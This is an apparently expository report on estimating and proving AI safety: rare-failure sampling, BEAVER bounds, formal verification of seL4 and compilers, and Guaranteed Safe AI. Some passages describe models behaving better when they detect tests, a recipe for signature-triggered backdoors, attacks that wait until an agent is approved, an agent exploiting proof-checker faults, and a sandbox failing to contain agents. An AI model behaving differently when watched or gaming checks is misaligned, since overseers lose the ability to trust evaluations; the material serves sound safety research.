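Importance sampling gives an estimate that is correct on average if the adjusted mix of prompts includes every kind that can cause a failure. In practice, the estimate can still be far too low if some of those kinds are too rare to appear in the sample.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice would be a particular token. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and generated inputs by drawing each token independently. To find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, they ran each model about 4 billion times per input type. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

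Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that needs no examples of failure. This method splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, but the second method might still work when examples are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

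Later work has extended both methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the artificial samples can give biased estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the answers to a single prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations to make it less safe, samples harmful answers from the altered model, and corrects for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding any harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause a model to use extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

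### Exact bounds for one prompt

A program with access to a model's next-token probabilities can measure the risk of a single prompt by adding them up instead of sampling responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to put sound bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt is acceptable.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colleague's email address, and an acceptable response must not contain it. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 60%, the address with 30% and something else with 10%.

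1. At the start, nothing is known, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0 and 1.
2. BEAVER looks at the most likely beginning, "Sorry". The response ends there 90% of the time, so 54% of all responses are certainly acceptable.
3. It then looks at the address, where the response ends 80% of the time. This makes 24% of all responses certainly unacceptable.
4. The other 22% is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 54% and 76%.

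Each further step can only tighten the bounds. BEAVER always expands the most likely unfinished response, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every response above a given probability in fewer steps. BEAVER needs no distribution over prompts, but it needs a program that checks whether each response is acceptable, and the bounds are only as meaningful as those checks.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in the verification competition. Responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task, many of them designed to provoke bad responses. "Risky" means the chance of an unacceptable response was proved to be more than 10%, and "safe" means it was proved to be at most 10%.

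| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses, and used less than a quarter of the computation. Each prompt took about two minutes.

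BEAVER's bounds are much better at exposing common failures than at ruling out rare ones. A prompt labelled "safe" may still cause a failure one time in ten. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxic text, an average of 22% of the probability remained unresolved when the search stopped. To prove a failure rate below one in a billion, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a billionth of the probability, and the number of responses to check grows rapidly with their length.

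BEAVER can also be combined with sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial prompts about private email addresses and verified each one. They showed with 95% confidence that every model was risky on at least 42% of the set. This figure is a statistical estimate for prompts drawn in that way, although the result for each sampled prompt is a proof. They also applied BEAVER to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

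### Proofs of average accuracy

A different kind of proof concerns a network's average performance over all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the network on each one would prove its exact accuracy. A compact proof avoids checking every input by using knowledge of how the network works. For example, if the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof can bound how much the rest of the network could disturb the answer.

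The researchers wrote 102 variants of such proofs and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, but with a better understanding of the network, a short proof could still give a fairly tight bound. The main obstacle was that small errors in each part of the explanation add up across the network, much as over-approximations do.

This method requires a complete description of the input distribution. Such a description is easy to give when every list of numbers is equally likely, but nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. A guarantee about the average can also allow many failures. For example, a proof of 99.99% accuracy would still allow 100,000 failures in a billion uses.

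### When the input looks like a test

The statistical methods above need prompts like those the model will receive in use. Levy and Perl cite a study in which even minor changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

A harder problem arises if a model behaves well because a prompt looks like a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Recognising a test can, but need not, change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) tested models for covert rule-breaking and found that they often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and that this belief made them break the rules less often. Hua and colleagues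 (2025) trained a model to write code differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activations so that it behaved as it would in normal use. This suggests a way to check for the problem, though the researchers had chosen the model's trigger themselves.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of evaluation changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) report only a limited effect. Their finding and reports of a larger effect can both be true, since the effect may depend on the model and on what the test measures.

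Suppose the developer's 10,000 tests found no failures, but only one test prompt in ten looks like real use. If the model always behaves well when a prompt looks like a test, only 1,000 of the tests are informative, and a billion uses could include 3 million failures. More realistic prompts make more of the tests informative. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, OpenAI estimates how often behaviours occur by simulating deployment, but this method is also less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

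### Attackers who wait for approval

An outside attacker can exploit differences between testing and use. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can tamper with an AI agent, for instance by changing its tools' responses. The attacker waits until the agent has been approved before attacking, so the assessment results are exactly what they would have been without an attacker.

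Suppose approval allows the agent to carry out H tasks without further inspection, an unattacked agent passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and the attack raises the failure rate from p to v. The attacker can then cause at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

extra failures on average. With 1,000 tasks, a rise from 1% to 51% and a 95% chance of passing, that is 475 extra failures. Making the test longer or stricter does not reduce this number as long as unattacked agents still pass as often, because no test can distinguish two systems that behave identically until it ends. The original statistical guarantee remains true, but it applies only to behaviour during the assessment.

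Singh tried this on a simulated banking agent. The agent passed all 48 assessments, and after each one it received four tasks with an attack and four without. The attack succeeded in 96 of 192 tasks. Of the 192 tasks without an attack, 191 produced a result, and none of these had a violation. In another experiment, a language model directed the attack and had to infer from unreliable signals when the assessment was over. Its average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 7% while the assessment was still running and 74% afterwards. Its attacks caused more violations than those of a model given random signals, although the difference was no longer clear when Singh counted missing results in the least favourable way.

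These experiments show what an attacker could do, not that models wait for approval on their own. The theorem also assumes that approval is permanent. If someone keeps watching the agent and can shut it down, the total number of extra failures can be limited even against an attacker who knows the monitoring rule. In Singh's test, monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks. Part of the reduction came from stopping the agent early, after about 12 tasks on average. The violation rate on the tasks it carried out fell only from 50% to 31%.

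### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A developer or supplier could also build the hidden behaviour into the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that testers who can only query such a model may have no practical way to find it. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It works roughly like this:

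1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Add a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.
3. If it is, change the output to whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, leave it alone.

A tester would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference between this model and the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of queries will reveal a difference. This result relies on the same kind of unproven assumption as the security of online banking, but few cryptographers doubt it.

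A statistical guarantee for this model can be true even though the key holder can make the model fail at will. Ordinary prompts almost never trigger the backdoor, so the failure rate on them is as low as the test suggests. But the universal claim, that the model fails on no prompt, is false. The small network in the first section had a similar bad edge, although here someone knows exactly where the failures are.

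Inspecting the weights might reveal the extra component, but Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors in some simple kinds of network that inspection does not reveal. A program surrounding the model can still enforce constraints, such as allowing only three answers or blocking payments to unknown accounts, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Failures nobody specified

Despite these limits, testing can find problems that nobody thought to specify in advance. A verifier checks only the property it is given, and BEAVER needs a program that recognises a bad response. Someone who reads a thousand conversations needs neither a formal property nor a program, and may notice that the model flatters users who describe dangerous plans, or gives worse advice in one language than in another.

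Reviewers can also use a sample to estimate the chance of encountering a kind of failure they haven't seen. Suppose they read 10,000 conversations, sort the failures into kinds, and find that 12 kinds occurred exactly once. An estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure at about 12 in 10,000. Like any statistical estimate, it holds only for conversations drawn in the same way, but nobody has to describe the new failure beforehand.

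Testing also works on systems of any size and doesn't require access to their internals. For a frontier model that gives long answers, it is often the only source of evidence about how the model itself behaves.

### Certificates for regulators

This is the main reason Levy and Perl want regulators to rely on sampling. The statistical tool in their proposal, RoMA, makes small random changes to an input and records the highest score the system gives any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's score will cross a chosen threshold.

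On small aircraft networks, where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models with random typing errors in the prompt, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

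That accuracy is useful for a limit of 5% but of little use for the aviation limit of one in a billion in Levy and Perl's example of an automatic braking system. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, where a normal distribution gives a probability of about one in a billion. Nobody has data that far out, so the figure depends entirely on the assumed shape, just as a tail forecast depends on its line. To combine results from many images, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumption about shape. But using it to establish a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Even the calculation behind the rule of three would take 4.6 billion clean tests. The braking example illustrates the procedure and does not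 report a certified failure rate for a real system.

RoMA also leaves out deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the risk for a public chatbot. I think such certificates make the most sense for failures that are fairly common and not caused by attackers, such as wrong answers about a company's refund policy. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests with no failures. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, and a developer could automate a test of that size and rerun it each time.

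## Formally verified software in use

A program that masks a language model's tokens or checks an agent's tool calls is ordinary software, as are the compiler and operating system it depends on. A bug in any of them could let a forbidden output through. Engineers have proved the code of a few such programs correct. Others have since attacked and tested these programs, so there is now a record of how well the proofs held up.

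### Proving an operating-system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost layer of an operating system. It starts programs, passes messages between them and controls which memory and devices each one can use. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009, for about 8,700 lines of C. They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and a more detailed one that also describes how. They then proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, which in turn is only what the abstract one allows. A safety property of the abstract specification therefore holds for the code too. The proof also implies that no request can crash the kernel or trap it in an infinite loop, whatever data comes with the request.

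Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that no step destroys. Suppose a program keeps a count n, which starts at 0. At each step it adds 1 if n is below 100, and otherwise does nothing. The proof that n never exceeds 100 has two parts:

1. At the start, n is at most 100.
2. If n is at most 100 before a step, it is at most 100 afterwards, because the step adds 1 only when n is 99 or less.

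Together these cover runs of any length without anyone having to run the program. The kernel needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools. Assuming 220 eight-hour days a year, each line of kernel code took about half an hour to write and four hours to prove. The developers expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only 6 person-years.

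Changes to the code can also take a lot of work. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But another change, which affected under 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took a person-year.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof uncovered 144 more, many of them simple slips. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, since nobody had yet tested the kernel as thoroughly as a commercial product.

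*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes later security proofs, which show that a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data without permission, or learn anything about it through the channels included in the model.

### What the kernel's proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions, including these:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
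- The hardware works as the model describes.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory.
- For secrecy, an attacker uses only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

The compiler used to be on this list. For some processors, an automatic tool now translates both the C code and the compiled program into a common form and proves that they match. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that, for one ARM processor family, the tool succeeded on every function in the main proof at a low level of compiler optimisation and on many functions at a higher level. The seL4 project warns that some properties hold only on certain platforms and configurations.

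A hardware fault can break a property that the software preserves. Suppose the count in the example above is 50, which is 0110010 in binary, and a cosmic ray flips the first digit. The count becomes 114. The program never adds 1 to a number that large, so the count stays at 114, above the proved limit of 100. The second part of the proof is still correct, but it covers only changes that the program makes. Memory that detects and corrects errors makes such faults rarer, but how much rarer has to be estimated statistically. Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of a memory chip so rapidly that nearby bits flip.

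### Hackers against a helicopter

The best-known trial of seL4 was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2013, DARPA hired professional hackers, called the Red Team, to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers broke in within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

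Boeing's engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They ran seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and divided that computer's software into isolated parts. They rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors, and left the camera software in a compartment running ordinary Linux.

DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that the Red Team then had six weeks to attack the new version, with access to the source code and design documents, and failed. The hackers next received full control of the camera compartment but could not break out of it. In February 2017 they attacked again during a flight with a safety pilot, through the camera software and an infected USB stick, and the helicopter kept flying safely. In 2021 DARPA invited everyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to attack a quadcopter built the same way. The programme manager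 told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded.

DARPA describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment, but the proofs do not go that far. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole system was still informal. The networking component was written in ordinary C, and the flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system. Ivory prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a component does its job. The Red Team was more measured in its final report, calling the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and noting no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components.

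The Red Team did not attack a helicopter with the same new design but no proofs, so encryption, authentication and the division into compartments might explain much of the improvement. The proofs add a reason to expect the kernel to keep the compartments apart under attacks the Red Team did not try.

### Where the bugs turned up

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched more broadly for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and used a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and simulates disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

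| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | Verdi could lose data if it crashed while replacing a saved copy |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to ignore repeated requests |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

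Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One crash did come from code that a tool generated from a proved function. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory listing the missing entries. The proof covered which list the function returns but not how much memory it uses.

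IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues showed this by changing seven lines to disable the feature, after which the program still passed verification. With that change, a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2 if the network duplicated the request. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and added a comment to the code saying so.

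Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs (last row) in more than eight months of work that included a specific search for them. They also reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is useful to testers because the faulty connecting code, tools and specifications were typically only a few hundred lines long. A toolkit aimed at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

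*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports more than 325 new bugs from three years of testing compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert has a proof that its output behaves as the source program does, but its translation errors were in parts the proof didn't cover. By early 2011, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no translation errors in the version then under development. A passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) calls it the only compiler tested in which the testing found none.

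Later tests made CompCert stop with internal errors, according to a reply to the blog post *Trust, But Verify* by Regehr, one of the testers. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only programs that the compiler finishes translating, so even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem.

### Why failed attacks never add up to a proof

A single input that makes a program misbehave proves the program unsafe, and anyone can check this by running the program on that input. Logicians call such an input a witness. The claim that no input makes the program misbehave has no such witness, because a successful run shows only that the program behaves correctly on one input.

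Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can close this gap. In modern terms, suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist.

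The result also applies to safety. Suppose M is any program and Q is a program known to misbehave. A third program can simulate M harmlessly and, if M stops, run Q. This third program misbehaves exactly when M stops, so a procedure that could recognise every unsafe program could also recognise every program that stops.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, ask whether AI changes this. They consider a system that proposes inputs likely to break a program, tries each one, and returns "safe" if none has worked when its budget runs out. They prove that such a system wrongly returns "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its inputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table of those programs could be used to correct its results. The corrected system would then correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, which is impossible.

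The theorem is consistent with better AI bug-finders being useful. A better system finds more of the bugs within a given budget, as Kang and Kim acknowledge, and the infinitely many programs it gets wrong might all be programs that no one would write.

The theorem also does not strictly apply to real computers, where the obstacle is the number of states rather than undecidability. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle someone could check them all. But even one kilobyte allows 2^8192 states, a number with almost 2,500 digits. Kang and Kim conclude that the defender is in practically the same position as with infinitely many states.

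### Why proofs are still possible

Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a count never exceeds 100. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given mathematical theory, but engineers can write programs with a proof in mind. The seL4 team made 54 changes to the C code just to make the proof easier. Kang and Kim recommend that engineers also design systems containing AI agents to be provable from the start.

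The neural networks in the earlier sections avoid the problem in another way. An image classifier or an ACAS Xu network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. Splitting on its ReLUs therefore eventually determines whether a property holds on a bounded set of inputs, though this may take too long to be practical.

Another option is to run an unproved program in a sandbox meant to block every forbidden action. Developers then need to prove that every way out passes through the sandbox's checks. Tests cannot establish this either, and in July 2026 a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated failed to contain AI agents.

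### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk to four places:

- The verifier may accept something that is not a proof. Rounding errors in neural network verifiers are one cause.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof may contradict itself.
- The specification may not say what people meant.
- The real system may be able to do something that the model leaves out.

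A contradiction in the theory is the least likely of these. If someone could prove an unsafe program safe, they could also prove it unsafe in the same theory by working through the run in which it misbehaves. A false safety proof would therefore expose a contradiction in mathematics that people have used and studied for a century. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the other three places, mostly the last, where the code around the proved part often behaved differently from what the proof assumed.

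seL4's developers consider a faulty verifier very unlikely, and tell worried readers to look at the hardware and other assumptions instead. Their verifier, Isabelle, relies on a small trusted core. Recent experience with Lean, another widely used proof checker, is less reassuring. Kang and Kim report that its developers fixed four faults in its core in 2026 that could have let it accept false proofs. AI systems had helped find all four, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a false statement in two different ways.

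A person's mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a fault in the checker. But training an AI system to get proofs accepted also rewards it for exploiting such faults. Running each proof through a second, independently written checker would help, because the same exploit would have to work on both.

### Proofs written by AI

One of the main objections to proofs like seL4's has been their cost, which AI may reduce. Language models can make many attempts at a proof, and the verifier rejects the bad ones. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that the programs meet the specifications.

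| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny's automatic solver fills in much of a proof, while Lean usually needs more of it written out. The sets of tasks also differ, so the language alone may not explain the gap between them. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, success rose from 68% to 96% within a year. These figures date from September 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI published around 720 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, though these proofs are not about software.

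These success rates do not show how much effort each line takes, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's four hours per line. The benchmark consists mostly of small, separate tasks, whereas much of the work on seL4 went into invariants that span the whole kernel. A fair comparison would also have to count failed attempts and the time people spend on the specification.

The benchmark supplies the specifications, but in practice someone has to write them. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input excludes that program, but not one that drops repeated values, so the specification must also require each value to appear as often as in the input. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, for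 instance by requiring a list to be both empty and longer than three items, every program passes.

A verifier can also accept a program without checking all of it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in verified code written by language models, cites the Dafny manual's account of annotations that introduce a statement without proof or switch off verification. A developer who uses AI-written proofs should search for these annotations or forbid them.

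People make such mistakes too. One of Chapar's test programs was supposed to check that a photo had arrived along with a post about it, but it checked the post twice. AI could make these mistakes more common, because a model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts its answer may end up with the empty list.

Fonseca and colleagues automated a useful test suggested by their experiment with IronFleet. Their tool disables parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require the disabled part. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it should. seL4's abstract specification alone is 4,900 lines long.

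## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The seL4 proofs cover what happens inside a helicopter's mission computer, but not where the helicopter flies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees that also cover an AI system's effects on the world, even if the system is more intelligent than people. Its seventeen authors include Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

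They doubt that testing alone can ever justify enough confidence in such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A Guaranteed Safe AI system would have three further components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
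- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification, using the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit

Suppose an AI program chooses the dose of a drug that a hospital patient receives every eight hours. In the world model, the patient's body removes between 30% and 60% of the drug between doses. The specification is that the body never contains more than 100 mg. The verifier can then prove that any doses of up to 30 mg are safe:

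1. At the start, the body contains none of the drug.
2. If it contains at most 100 mg after one dose, at most 70 mg is left eight hours later.
3. Another dose of up to 30 mg brings the total to at most 100 mg.

The hospital can therefore use any AI, as long as the hospital blocks doses above 30 mg. Dalrymple and colleagues are similarly neutral about how developers build the AI.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a guarantee can be a proof of this kind, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit which improves as the computer runs for longer. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a sound limit with a proof short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least report how much it has left unchecked when it stops.

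### Why outcomes need a world model

"No dose exceeds 30 mg" is a property of the program's outputs, so anyone can check it without knowing anything about the human body. A property of outcomes, such as "the body never contains more than 100 mg", can be true for one patient and false for another who receives the same doses. If a patient's kidneys remove only 10% of the drug in eight hours, 30 mg doses build up towards 300 mg.

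The proofs for shields and safe following distances needed models of robots and traffic because they were about outcomes, whereas the rules for language models' tokens and tool calls were about outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want such models for much less orderly environments, and they rank the ways to get one by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | In the drug example |
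| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Trust the program's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts drug levels |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against some that people wrote | AI proposes many equations and gives each a probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Pharmacologists check every equation |
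| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A proof connects drug removal to physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The limit must hold whatever the body does |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At Level 0, the developer makes assumptions without stating them, whereas at Level 5 the verifier may not assume anything about the world, so the claim has to hold even if bodies never remove the drug. In that case, four doses of 30 mg put 120 mg in the body, which exceeds the 100 mg limit.

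The claim that no dose exceeds 30 mg can still be made at Level 5, assuming only that the computer runs its software correctly. Few useful claims about outcomes, such as "nobody gets hurt", could be made at that level, so it is much better suited to properties of outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to mix levels within one system, perhaps using Level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for its interactions with people.

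Level 4 also has a gap, because even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends partly on the state of a person's cells, which someone has to measure.

### People as a set of possibilities

An accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complicated to audit, and might itself be an advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically instead. The model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. A behaviour in the set may be random.

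For the hospital, the model might include the assumption that a nurse gives each dose up to an hour late. An auditor can understand and challenge that assumption without a theory of why nurses are late. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to leave out of the model, as with other drivers' behaviour in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Giving each theory a weight

Bengio's approach, which the proposal includes in the Guaranteed Safe AI family, uses probabilities throughout. The system assigns weights that add up to 1 across many theories of how the world works. As data arrives, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the theories that predicted it best. The system rejects an action if the theories together assign too high a probability to harm.

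Bengio and colleagues proved limits on harm for systems like this later in 2024. A simple limit of this kind starts from the average risk of an action:

average risk = sum over all theories of (weight × risk according to that theory)

One term in the sum belongs to the true theory, and no term is negative. So

true risk ≤ average risk / weight of the true theory.

We don't know which theory is true, so we can't look up its weight, but a standard result about Bayes' rule limits how far that weight can fall. With probability at least 95%, it never drops below 5% of its starting value, however much data arrives. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, its weight then stays at or above 0.05%. An action with an average risk of one in a billion then has a true risk of at most two in a million.

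The nondeterministic drug model assigns no weights to removal rates, so it treats a rate of 30% like any other possible rate, even if no patient has ever had it. In the Bayesian version, a theory that keeps predicting badly loses weight, which allows more actions. However, the limit on risk holds only if the true theory has a nonzero weight from the start.

Computers also usually can't apply Bayes' rule exactly over so many theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights, or sampling theories and refining the sample. Both methods should approach the right answer with more computation, but convergence alone is only Level 6 on their verifier scale. Level 8 requires a bound on the error that remains when the computation stops.

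### Between one distribution and all of them

The proposal also aims to cover Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. In its formal definition, a world model gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, the model is nondeterministic. Anything in between is a credal set, which gives partial information about the probabilities.

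An interval Markov model is a practical example. It lists states and the possible moves between them, with a range in place of each probability. Suppose each step of a process fails with an unknown probability between 0.001 and 0.01, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is then between

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% and 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%.

The probability of failure may even change from step to step, as long as it stays in the range. A verifier could prove that the risk is below 70%, but could neither prove nor disprove that it is below 50%. Other assumptions lead to very different answers:

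| Assumption about each step | Risk over 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Independent, probability somewhere from 0.001 to 0.01 | 9.5% to 63.4% |
| Independent, one fixed probability, all values in the range equally likely | 40% |
| The same, but equally likely on a logarithmic scale | 30% |
| Probability from 0.001 to 0.01, steps linked in an unknown way | 0.1% to 100% |
| Each step may or may not fail | 0% to 100% |

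The second and third rows each give a single number, but only under an assumption that nothing in the example supports. In the fourth row, the result is 0.1% if all the steps fail together, and 100 × 0.01, or 100%, if no two ever fail in the same run. Assuming independence therefore narrows the answer more than the range does.

The range often comes from tests. Four failures in 1,000 independent trials would give almost exactly this range, at 95% confidence. Forty failures in 10,000 trials would narrow it, putting the risk over 100 steps between about 25% and 42%. A guarantee that relies on a range estimated from tests is statistical, even if a verifier proves everything that follows from the range.

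Credal sets also cause trouble when a system learns. Suppose someone chooses "heads" or "tails" by an unknown method and secretly writes it down before a fair coin lands. A cautious agent, which judges each choice by its worst expected result, is offered a bet that wins £3 on heads and loses £2 on tails. The agent takes the bet because the expected gain is 50p whatever the person wrote.

Now the agent learns that the coin matches the note, but not which side came up. The chance of heads is now the chance that the person wrote "heads", which could be zero. The worst case is a certain loss of £2, so the agent pays £1 to cancel the bet. If the coin and the note don't match, the agent reasons the same way and also cancels. It therefore always loses £1 on a bet that was good under every distribution in the set.

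The agent's mistake is to use a different worst case after each answer. If there is a match, it plans for a person who always writes "tails", and if there isn't, for one who always writes "heads". Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, avoids this. For each distribution, the agent keeps track of the probability that distribution gave to the observation, and of what its plan would have gained had the observation been different. It then finds the worst case for the whole plan, which is still a gain of 50p, so it keeps the bet.

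### How far to trust the model

Even a proof that contains no probabilities needs a judgement about whether the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

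(1 − ε)^n.

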